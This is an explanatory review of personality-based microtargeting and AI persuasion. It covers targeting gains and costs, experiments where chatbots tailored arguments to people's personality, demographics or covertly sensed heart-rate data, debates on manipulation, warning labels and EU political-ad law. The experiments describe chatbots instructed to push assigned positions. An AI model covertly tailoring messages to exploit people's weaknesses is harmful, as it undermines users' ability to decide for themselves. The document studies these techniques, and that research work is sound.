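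This result is for a model from 2023, which wrote its messages in one attempt from one set of instructions. Newer models are far more capable and may tailor better, but their generic messages may also have improved. The study also didn't tailor messages to personality. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* similarly found that AI-written messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no evidence that customising them worked better than one generic message.

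### Why the gain is often small

Shchetkina and Berman's formula explains how tailored messages can persuade people and still add little. Suppose there are two messages, and people's responses to each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Starting from good conditions for targeting and adding one problem at a time gives:

| Conditions | Targeting gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Equally good messages, unrelated responses, perfect knowledge of who prefers which | 1.13 |
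| Responses to the two messages correlate 0.8 | 0.50 |
| One message is also 1 point better on average | 0.15 |
| The sender's predictions of who prefers which also correlate only 0.35 with the truth | 0.002 |

In the last row, the sender should give the better message to about 99 in every 100 people, which leaves almost nothing to tailor. If the two messages were equally good, the same poor predictions would yield a gain of 0.18 points. Using 0.35 favors personality targeting, because that is the average accuracy of personality estimates from social-media data, and it would apply here only if personality fully determined which message each person preferred.

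Real messages often have these problems. Shchetkina and Berman estimated a correlation of 0.8 in one of the flu-vaccination trials. Messages also differ a lot in quality. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford points out that in the experiments by Simchon and colleagues on matching political ads to openness, ratings differed far more from ad to ad than they changed with personalisation. A campaign would therefore gain much more by replacing a weak ad with a strong one than by matching its existing ads to people.

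Knowing more about people helps in some cases. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* tested messages that encouraged people to choose efficient light bulbs. The best single message, about energy independence, gave an average energy intensity of 1.88, where lower is better. Choosing each person's message using the 20 most useful facts about them reduced this to 1.84. With only ten facts, the advantage was 0.01 (1.86 against 1.87). An improvement of 0.01 can cut energy use by more than 0.5%, so even a small gain may be worth having if the data is cheap.

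### What narrow audiences and extra versions cost

A sender also has to pay for targeting, and it can lose more from reaching fewer people than it spends on the data. Ahmadi, Abou Nabout and Skiera (2025), in *Precision Paradox*, give the example of a New York fitness club that could advertise to one million Spotify listeners or only to the 50,000 interested in fitness. Without targeting, 1% of listeners click, 2% of those buy, and each sale earns $250, which comes to 5 cents per listener. Each listener costs 1 cent to reach, so the club makes a profit of $40,000.

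The targeted ad costs 1.4 cents per listener, or $700 in all. To earn the same $40,000, the club would need about 81 cents from each fitness enthusiast, 16 times as much as from an ordinary listener. If clicks, purchases and earnings per sale all rose by the same proportion, each would have to be about 2.5 times as high. Click-through rates rarely rise that much.

This calculation assumes that the club can afford to reach all one million people. Suppose its whole budget is $700. Without targeting, it could reach 70,000 listeners and bring in $3,500, or 5 cents from each. With targeting, it would reach 50,000 and need only 7 cents from each to bring in the same amount, an increase of 40%. So targeting makes more sense for a small business than for a national advertiser that could reach everybody.

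A sender who tailors messages without narrowing the audience still has to find out which version suits which people. Tappin's team needed more than 23,000 people to do this for two policies. Language models have made the versions easier to write, but not easier to test in this way.

Targeting by weather or crowding has smaller drawbacks of this kind. A sender that waits for a sunny day delays its message but doesn't have to exclude anyone, since most places get some sun eventually. The sender also doesn't need personal profiles, although the subway experiment required the phone company to know which train people were on.

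### No direct comparison with place or situation

No published experiment appears to have compared personality with location or situation on the same people and the same product. Hackenburg and Margetts included location, but not personality, among their ten characteristics. GPT-4's messages were no more or less persuasive when it used location than when it used another characteristic, and none of the ten made its messages more persuasive than the generic one.

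It would be unfair to set the doubling of sales on crowded trains against the beauty campaign's 54%, because a situation can make people readier to buy whatever the message says. A fairer approach is to compare how much each study gained over giving everyone its best single message:

| Study | What the sender used | Gain over one message for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tappin's team, single-issue ads | One characteristic, such as party | About 70% more persuasion |
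| Tappin's team, multi-issue ads | Characteristics such as knowledge and race | None |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | None |
| Beauty campaign | Extraversion, from Likes | 11% more purchases, possibly by chance |
| Crossword campaign | Openness, from Likes | None |
| German fashion shop | Loss aversion, from browser data | 1.6% more revenue |
| Flu texts, Penn Medicine and Geisinger | Health records and demographics | 18% more vaccinations |
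| Flu texts, Walmart | Health records and demographics | 4% more vaccinations |

The percentages describe different outcomes, so small differences between them mean little. The largest gains came from tailoring to facts closely related to the decision, such as party for a political issue or past vaccinations for a flu jab. Gains from tailoring to personality were smaller and less certain. The table omits the weather, crowding and location experiments because their published gains are differences between conditions or places, not between a tailored message and the best single one.

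Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found a slight advantage for messages fitted to the situation, but this doesn't settle the question either, because few of those situations involved weather or place.

The railway company could test this on its own weekend tickets by randomly dividing its email list into three groups. It would send one group its best single ad, another an ad chosen by the weekend's weather forecast, and the third an ad chosen by each customer's estimated extraversion. If 2% of customers normally bought a ticket, the company would need about 81,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.2%.

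## Does generative AI make personality tailoring more effective?

Generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that writes text or makes pictures on request, has made tailored messages much cheaper to produce, but it is less clear that it has made tailoring more persuasive. Showing that requires comparing a tailored message with a generic one from the same AI, and experiments that do so have had mixed results. The clearest gain came from a chatbot that fitted its arguments to people's circumstances and values, but matching its tone to their personality had no reliable effect.

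### What has become cheaper

The beauty campaign's gain of about £1,200 from matching ads to personality might not have covered the cost of a second set of ads. If AI can produce that set for almost nothing, a gain of this size becomes worthwhile, provided it is real.

AI also makes it practical to write a separate version of a message for every personality profile. A sender who rates each person as low, medium or high on each of the Big Five traits has 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles. Hiring copywriters to produce 243 versions of a ticket ad would be too expensive for a railway, but a chatbot can write each version when it encounters someone with that profile.

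The sender still has to estimate each person's traits, and the estimates are often wrong. Testing also takes as many people as before. Showing each of the 243 versions to just 500 people would take 121,500 people, about five times as many as Tappin's team needed to learn which political ads suited whom. In practice, a sender would probably skip the tests and rely on the AI to predict what extraverts like.

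### ChatGPT's ads for extraverts and introverts

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested that idea on 1,788 people. They gave GPT-3 or ChatGPT a one-sentence request that named a product and a trait, then showed people the resulting messages.

In the first experiments, people saw two iPhone ads side by side, one written for each end of a personality trait, and marked which they found more effective. Those who scored higher on openness, conscientiousness or extraversion tended to favour the ad for the high end of that trait, but agreeableness made no difference. In a repeat with ads for Nike sneakers, only openness and extraversion mattered. Telling people that AI had written the ads, or that it had tailored them to personality, did not detectably change the iPhone results.

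People rarely see two versions of an ad together, so the team then showed 192 people the iPhone ads one at a time and asked how much they would pay for the phone, up to $1,000. After adjusting for each person's answers to the other ads, the team found that people one standard deviation higher in extraversion offered about $33 more after seeing the extravert ad. In a stricter test, 320 people each saw only the extravert ad or only the introvert ad. Matching still raised their ratings of the ad, but it had no detectable effect on how much they would pay.

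Only the final study compared tailored ads with generic ones. The team went back to 297 people whose personalities it had measured months earlier, identified each person's most unusual trait and had ChatGPT write an ad for it. Everyone also saw a generic ad for the same product. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the tailored ad first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more. When the team compared each person's own answers to the two ads, the difference in what they would pay fell to $58. For sneakers, the tailored ads did slightly better on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

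The Rome result is encouraging for tailoring, but the study can't separate the effect of matching an ad to someone's personality from the effect of a livelier ad, because nobody in it saw an ad written for someone else's trait. The generic ad was one of five that ChatGPT wrote from a simple request, and nobody had selected the best of them. The tailored ads also contained ideas that might have appealed to most people. One ad for people low in conscientiousness told readers to sleep in and asked "who cares about schedules and plans?", which may sound just as good to an organised person on holiday.

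Matz and colleagues also tried giving ChatGPT a person's whole profile. The ads had a sentence for openness, then one for extraversion, then one for conscientiousness, so the team used a single trait instead. Newer models may blend traits better, but at that time ads written for each of the 243 profiles would have been rather clumsy.

### AI ads against human ads

AI could also help a sender by writing better messages than a person would. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that readers can easily mistake for a comparison of tailored and untailored ads.

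The first study used one-line ads for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 wrote one line for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, and two human-written lines for the same traits came from earlier research. Each of the 400 participants saw one line, then rated the ad and how likely they were to buy the phone. They then saw all four lines and chose a favourite. The AI lines got 51.1% of the choices and the human lines 48.9%.

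These percentages cover participants of all personalities, so they are weak evidence on whether matching messages to personality works. The trait a line appealed to mattered more than whether a human or AI wrote it. The two openness lines accounted for 58% of choices, 32% for the human-written one and 26% for the AI-written one.

The ratings come closer to testing the effect of personality. After reading the AI's openness line, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. The human-written line did at least as well, with 4.33 against 3.68. But these scores compare different people reading the same ad, and open people may be keener on new phones anyway. The neuroticism ads scored slightly lower with the people they were meant for than with everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance.

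The second experiment used ads based on general persuasion principles, such as expert authority or scarcity, instead of personality. A new group of 800 people chose between complete human-made and AI-generated ads, including pictures, and preferred the AI ads by 59.1% to 40.9%. The AI ads did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and had no significant lead with appeals to scarcity (51.5%).

Neither experiment compared a tailored AI ad with an untailored one, so the rise from 51.1% to 59.1% doesn't show that AI does better without tailoring. The second experiment also used much newer models, AI-made pictures and different participants, and one of the researchers picked the best of several AI ads for each principle. Any of these differences could explain the rise.

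Across other studies, AI and human writers have been about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, although results varied considerably between studies. Its search ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only one of its twelve comparisons involved personalisation. A sender can therefore expect to save money by having AI write the messages, but these results don't show whether tailoring them helps.

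### Donation appeals for the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured real donations in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person read six short social-media posts for six real cancer charities and could divide a bonus of only ten cents between the charities and themselves.

Human writers wrote three of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three included a generic post, a post tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and a "falsely personalized" post tailored to the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man's falsely personalized post would be one meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

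The AI posts raised slightly more than the human ones. In the first experiment, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, the average AI post received 14.2% of a person's bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, the human writers were ordinary Americans who competed for $10 prizes and tailored posts only to people like themselves. The average AI post received 13.3% and the average human post 10.5%.

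Tailoring brought no significant gain over generic posts in the first experiment, but it did in the second:

| Second experiment | Share of the bonus per post (human and AI posts) | Rated persuasiveness, 1 to 7 (AI posts only) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader | 13.7% | 4.93 |
| Generic | 11.1% | 4.94 |
| Tailored to the opposite profile | 11.0% | 4.55 |

The two columns lead to opposite conclusions about tailoring. For donations, tailoring gained 2.6 percentage points when the personality guess was right and lost only 0.1 when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, a sender would need to guess correctly about 4% of the time (0.1 ÷ 2.7). For ratings of the AI posts, tailoring gained nothing when the guess was right and lost 0.39 points when it was wrong, so it would not help at any level of accuracy.

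Donations are the better measure because people gave up real money. But the AI posts were the same in both experiments, and the gain appeared in only one. The six charities also drew on the same ten cents, so a larger share for one post may only have meant less for another. The false profiles were wrong about nearly everything, whereas a sender's mistakes would usually be smaller.

False tailoring didn't significantly lower the ratings of the human posts in either experiment. The most likely reason is that the human writers followed their instructions less thoroughly than GPT-4.5 did, so their posts were less of a mismatch for the wrong reader. If so, AI makes it more important to estimate people's personalities correctly, even as it makes tailored messages cheaper to write.

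### Debating GPT-4

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer objections. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) suggests that personalisation may help more in a conversation than in a single message of about 200 words.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested tailored persuasion but did not measure personality. In ten-minute online debates, 900 Americans argued about propositions, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent also knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation, and GPT-4 had instructions to use these facts to persuade.

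Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The team then calculated how much each kind of opponent changed the odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view, compared with an ordinary human opponent:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
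| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the ordinary human opponent. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

That figure mixes the effect of using AI with the effect of personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error. The correct value is P = 0.07, and they no longer conclude that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

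A 48.7% increase in the odds would still matter a great deal if it were real, but an experiment with 150 debates of each kind was too small to settle whether it is. On average, participants also moved further towards the side they had been told to argue, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal data. Part of the apparent gain may therefore be that people's opinions hardened less.

The team found hardly any difference in wording between GPT-4's debate text with and without the data. If the data did help, it was probably through the choice of arguments rather than the style.

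### An adviser that knows your job and your values

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated those two possibilities. They asked 240 Americans who had already invested in shares to rank three companies as long-term investments. The companies were real drug makers, labelled A, B and C, and the team chose them so that a sensible investor could defend any order.

Each person then discussed the ranking with a chatbot running GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The team assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for, whatever the person thought. Every chatbot used the same facts and six steps: it announced its ranking, defended its first choice, compared its first choice with its second, compared its second with its third, restated its criteria, and summed up.

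The team varied two things independently. The first was whether the chatbot matched its style to the participant's personality. Participants had filled in a 20-item Big Five questionnaire, and the team classed them as low, medium or high on each trait. When matching was on, the chatbot adjusted the length, tone, punctuation and hedging of its replies to that profile, so a strong extravert got exclamation marks and emojis. Otherwise, it wrote plain statements in a flat tone.

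The other was context matching, which gave the chatbot the person's age group, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and answers to a questionnaire about values. The chatbot had to tie every reply to some fact about the person's life. For example, it might connect a company's steady sales to the person's preference for things that last, or discuss risk in terms of their household income.

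The researchers randomly gave a quarter of the participants style matching, a quarter context matching, a quarter both and a quarter neither. Each figure in the table is an average over 120 people:

| | Style matching off | Style matching on | Context matching off | Context matching on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
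| Shift in stated likelihood of investing, towards the AI's view (at most 200) | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

The second row adds up how many places the three companies moved towards the positions the AI had given them. Swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2.

Context matching raised the share of people who changed their ranking of the companies by 24 percentage points, and it moved people closer to the AI's ranking. Style matching appeared to raise the share who changed their ranking by 12.5 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested (the p-value rose from .044 to .351). Even if style matching did lead some people to reorder the companies, it didn't move them closer to the AI's ranking.

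There are reasons not to dismiss style matching altogether. Participants barely noticed it. They rated how similar the chatbot's way of communicating was to their own, and how tailored to them, at an average of 5.23 out of 7 with style matching and 4.72 without. The gap on the equivalent question about context was much larger, 5.57 against 3.39. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably. And because the chatbot used personality only to set its tone, the experiment didn't test tailoring like that of Hirsh's team, whose phone ads promised different benefits for each trait.

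The context result has limits too. Only part of the additional reshuffling brought people closer to the AI's ranking, and context matching had no effect on how likely they said they were to invest. Nobody had money at stake. The team gave the chatbot demographics and values together, so it is unclear whether the effect came from psychological characteristics (values) or from demographics such as income. Nobody talked to a chatbot with the wrong profile, so the experiment can't show how much harm a sender's mistakes would do.

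A chatbot could also respond to someone's state at that moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with only 24 people, participants rated a chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it secretly received their heart-rate and pupil data.

### When tailored conversation puts people off

Other experiments have found that using personal details can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and a GPT-5.4 assistant argued that they were exaggerating. The assistant always made the same arguments, but some versions explained them with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some used a warm tone, with praise and emojis.

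The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding personal analogies alone or warmth alone each reduced this effect by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. In every version, more than half of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it, and neither analogies nor warmth detectably changed that share.

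The assistant said it would use the person's background before giving its analogies, which may have made it sound like a salesman. The analogies also made its answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about floods or budgets, which Yazan and colleagues suggest may have diluted the arguments. Context may have helped in the stock experiment because a person's income and plans were relevant to which shares to buy.

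Measuring people only once can't show whether they would get used to a chatbot that knows them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed 992 people who discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They compared three versions of the chatbot. One remembered nothing from day to day, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a description of the person based on a long survey that included psychological questionnaires.

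People clearly noticed when the chatbot was personalised, but they didn't feel closer to it than others felt to the version without memory. They also didn't accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Closeness grew over the five days with all three versions, so repeated use mattered more than personalisation.

After the first conversation, people who had talked to either personalised version were less willing to follow its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap narrowed over the following days. Something in the instructions to personalise, rather than the personal data, probably put people off, because on the first day the version with summaries had the same instructions but no earlier conversations to draw on. The chatbot was giving advice and wasn't trying to sell a product or a policy, so the results don't directly measure persuasion.

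In an exploratory analysis, it also found that the number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. This matters to senders because, if the result holds up, a chatbot with a memory will gradually collect a better digital footprint than one without, even if it is no more persuasive at first.

### What makes an AI persuasive, if not the profile

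Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4's tailored political messages did no better than its generic one. Hackenburg later led a much larger study of political conversations with AI, with about 77,000 participants. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the researchers tried personalising the conversations by putting personal data in the chatbot's instructions, training it further on examples, or using a second model to score possible replies for the particular person.

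All of this personalisation had a small effect on persuasion compared with prompting (instructions about which rhetorical strategy to use) and post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text). Yazan and colleagues more bluntly describe personalisation in the same study as ineffective. They also report that the AI's arguments were more persuasive when they were dense with information. Rahman and colleagues cite the study and another large one as evidence that relevant facts are central to AI persuasion.

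This helps to explain why tailoring adds so little. If a chatbot persuades people mainly by giving them facts they hadn't heard, the facts that work on an extravert will probably work on an introvert too. In Shchetkina and Berman's formula, that would mean people's responses to different messages are highly correlated, so the gain from targeting is small. AI can quickly produce relevant facts on almost any subject, which may be a larger advantage than knowing the listener's personality. Yazan and colleagues note that inaccurate claims can be as persuasive as accurate ones.

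Generative AI may have a modest advantage over human experts in writing messages. Meguellati and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-4 did about as well as political campaign professionals overall and better on some topics, but adapting messages to the audience brought only limited gains.

Without an untailored AI for comparison, researchers can easily credit tailoring with persuasion that has other causes. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, every chatbot adapted to the participant's political preferences, and when the researchers looked back over the results, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included chatbots without personalisation and found no significant difference between the two kinds. A study by Costello and colleagues has the same limitation as the first three experiments.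 Conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months, but every conversation was personalised, so the study can't show whether personalisation helped.

### Paid participants and real audiences

Nearly all of these experiments paid people for their attention. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the debates, describes recruiting Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and paying them £2.50 for about 16 minutes. In the stock experiment, people could rank the companies again only after sending five messages. Akbulut and colleagues paid $20 an hour, or about $43 for five sessions, plus a $4 bonus for finishing. They also sent reminders, but nearly one in ten people who started still dropped out.

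A voter who gets a text from a campaign's chatbot has no such reason to keep talking. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1% of them hold a full conversation with the chatbot. If an untailored chatbot changes the minds of 5% of those 1,000 people, it persuades 50. A tailored one that changes the minds of 6% persuades 60, but the campaign could also persuade 60 by getting 1.2% of people to talk to the untailored chatbot. When so few people reply, the opening text can easily matter more than tailoring the conversation to each person.

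Studies with paid participants could also understate the effect of tailoring. They require people to read even a generic message, whereas a scrolling user may stop only for an ad that seems relevant. If tailoring works mainly by attracting attention, an experiment that guarantees attention will miss most of its effect. The beauty campaign offers little support for this, because its matched ads attracted no more clicks than the mismatched ones, but the matched crossword ads did attract more.

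Most of the experiments also asked for opinions and decisions minutes after the message, and few of the decisions had consequences. For example, people added $117 to the price they would pay for a weekend in Rome, but only by moving a slider. None of the experiments tracked what people later bought or how they voted, so they can't show how much of an effect would last until then.

The gap between paid and real audiences is probably smallest where people go to a chatbot for advice, because they have chosen the conversation and want an answer. Rahman and colleagues report that over 200 million people a month use generative AI for help with their finances, and that a fifth of the Americans who had followed its suggestions did so immediately, without asking follow-up questions. However, they instructed their own chatbot to argue for a particular ranking. An ordinary assistant would use what it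 knows about someone to argue for a position only if its owner or an advertiser gave it one.

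## When is it manipulation, and what protects people from it?

A message matched to someone's personality is manipulative when it exploits a weakness instead of giving the person a good reason, but not simply because it is matched. Exploiting a weakness is easier when the person can't tell why they received the message. In experiments, warning labels barely reduced the appeal of matched ads. European law restricts the data used for personality targeting, especially in politics, but doesn't ban the technique.

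### The case against it

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) build on this definition in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Psychometric micro-targeting can meet every part of the definition. The sender chooses the words deliberately, and the recipient rarely knows that anyone has estimated their personality. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* argues that microtargeting makes covert influence more effective and efficient.

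Some traits are close to weaknesses, and companies that know about them can use them against their customers. An alarm company could send stories about night-time burglaries to people it has identified as anxious, and an online casino could offer people with a tendency to gamble a free bet just after they have lost money. In politics, Cambridge Analytica made an ad with scenes of violent chaos for voters it had classed as neurotic.

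The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a law on political advertising, warns that senders can also choose the moments and places at which people are most sensitive to a message. So macro-targeting can be manipulative too, for example if a lender advertises expensive loans outside a betting shop.

Another complaint is that senders can tell different people different things. Carrella and colleagues point out that opponents can't challenge a promise that only the sender and the recipient have seen, so a party could make contradictory promises to different voters. Dobber and colleagues add that a politician who won on many separate issues may struggle to know what voters elected them to do. This objection is stronger against messages tailored to people's opinions than against messages tailored to their personality, because a party that describes the same housing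 policy in a lively tone to extraverts and a calm one to introverts has promised both groups the same thing.

### The case for it

Good communicators adapt to their listeners. A nurse who gives a nervous patient more reassurance and a busy one a shorter explanation isn't manipulating either of them. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly let tutors and weight-loss services persuade them because they want help reaching a goal.

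Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues make a similar argument about politics. They imagine Alice, a 20-year-old with no interest in politics, who sees a party's ad about university funding on Facebook, looks up the party and perhaps votes for it. A television campaign might never have reached her. Parties could also use targeted ads to raise subjects that matter to only a few people and rarely feature in national campaigns.

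Health campaigns are the most appealing example because the recipient benefits. But the vaccination studies by Lu and by the two American health systems suggest that health services have a better reason to look up people's appointments than to estimate their personalities.

Secrecy may not be what makes influence wrong, either. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Klenk, who gives counterexamples to the idea that manipulation must be covert. For instance, someone can openly make a friend feel guilty until the friend gives in. Much harmless influence also goes unnoticed, as when a teacher picks an example that a particular pupil will like.

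### Telling the cases apart

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how a message works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents the facts in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. By this test, the railway company's two weekend ads are acceptable, because a night out and a quiet journey are both real reasons to buy a ticket. The phone ad that Hirsh's team wrote for people high in neuroticism, which promised safety, is acceptable if the phone really does make its owner safer. The ad would be manipulative if the company invented a danger to frighten its readers.

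Many messages do both, which makes the test hard to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body.

One useful test is whether the recipient would object on learning how the sender chose the message. The railway's customers probably wouldn't mind, while the casino's would have good reason to be angry. The source of the data matters too. Someone who fills in a questionnaire to get messages in a style they like has agreed to the tailoring, unlike someone whose personality was inferred from their Likes. In politics, it also matters whether people outside the audience can see the message, because they may need to answer it.

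Dobber and colleagues describe a case that fails nearly every test. DENK, the Dutch party that advertised to owners of a particular SIM card, experimented with a fake ad in the name of Geert Wilders's Freedom Party. The ad promised to "cleanse the Netherlands" after the election and was meant to scare DENK's own supporters into voting. It would have been a lie on a billboard too, but Wilders's party could have seen it there and denied it.

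### Do warning labels work?

If secrecy is part of the problem, telling people about the targeting might help. Carrella and colleagues tested this in three studies, using a popup that warned people when a political ad matched their personality.

They recruited people who had scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness, so that each ad would clearly match or not match. The ads were real British Facebook ads that the team's reading-habits model had scored for openness, shown without pictures or the advertiser's name. Each person rated 15 ads in random order, ten that matched their openness and five that didn't. For five of the matched ads, chosen at random, a popup covered the ad until the person closed it.

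In the first study, the popup explained psychological microtargeting and its dangers. In the other two, it said more briefly that the ad seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably the result of microtargeting. The third study repeated the second with people who had never taken part in the team's research. The table shows the average ratings of persuasiveness, from 1 to 5:

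| Study | People | Unmatched ads | Matched ads with a warning | Matched ads without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Matched ads did better in every study. On average, the warning removed only about 0.04 points of their 0.18-point advantage, or roughly a quarter. Its effect was statistically significant only in the third study, and barely (p = .046).

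Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning made no practical difference, because its effect was reliably within 0.126 points of zero in all three studies. But that margin is more than half the size of the matched ads' advantage. The studies therefore show that warnings don't cancel the advantage, but they don't rule out a modest reduction.

The team suggests several reasons for the weak result. Participants knew the information about them came from surveys they had answered on the same website, which may have seemed less intrusive than tracking across the internet. People also tend to accept personalised services more readily than the data collection behind them. Some may even have taken the warning as a sign that the ad would suit them.

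Another possibility, as in the team's earlier openness studies, is that some people agreed with an ad's cause, so a warning about its style gave them no reason to change their minds. The studies also measured only ratings, so a warning could still discourage people from clicking on an ad or sharing it.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had more success helping people spot ads aimed at them, by first telling them how extraverted they were. But they didn't measure persuasion, and the popup studies suggest that people can know an ad is aimed at them and still like it. Carrella and colleagues propose testing the two methods together.

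### How people judge AI campaigners

Labels could also protect people by making senders look bad, which would discourage senders from using the technique. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how people judge campaigns that use AI. In February and March 2026, the researchers asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 people in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them, then to imagine that a campaign with a different view wanted to talk to them about it. They randomly varied whether the campaign used a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade them.

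The table shows how much each change moved the answers on a seven-point scale:

| Judgement | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contact is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| I think worse of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
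| I would avoid future campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| I would take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |

People thought worse of a campaign that used AI, but they were no less willing to talk to its chatbot. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot than others. The penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade didn't reinforce each other in either country, and in Britain they partly overlapped, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI to make an attempt to persuade seem even worse.

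Participants only imagined these conversations, and nobody told them that the campaign would match its messages to their personality. Still, the results suggest that a campaign loses some goodwill when it admits to using AI. That could lead campaigns to avoid chatbots, or to hide their use if no law requires a label.

### Could software flag matched messages?

Participants in the second and third popup studies read in the instructions that a browser extension had generated the warnings. A real extension would need to estimate the user's personality from a questionnaire or their posts. It would score the text of each ad with a model like the one trained on Reddit readers, and show a warning when the score was unusually close to the user's estimated personality.

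Such software would flag many ads that nobody had targeted. Suppose 5% of the political ads that a very open woman sees target her openness, and 30% of the rest happen to suit her. Out of 100 ads, software that caught every targeted one would flag 5 correctly and about 28 wrongly, so about 15% of its warnings would be right. Carrella and colleagues faced a similar problem and removed government advice, such as COVID-19 measures, after the first study because the popup could have made sound scientific advice look like microtargeting.

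The Reddit-trained model is also poor at identifying text for extraverts, and it ignores pictures. The user would have to give the software the profile she wants to keep from advertisers, although the software could store it on her own device. Software on her device also has no access to what the sender told other people. The sender and the platform know who got which message and why, so requiring them to disclose this is more reliable than guessing from the text.

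### What European law says

The EU's rules for political ads are the strictest. Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Article 18 lets a sender use personal data to target or deliver online political ads only if:

- the sender collected the data from the person concerned;
- the person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent;
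- the sender does no profiling with sensitive data.

Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Sensitive data includes information about health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, and political or religious beliefs, but not personality. A party could therefore, in principle, invite people to fill in a Big Five questionnaire and, with their explicit consent, send them ads tailored to their results.

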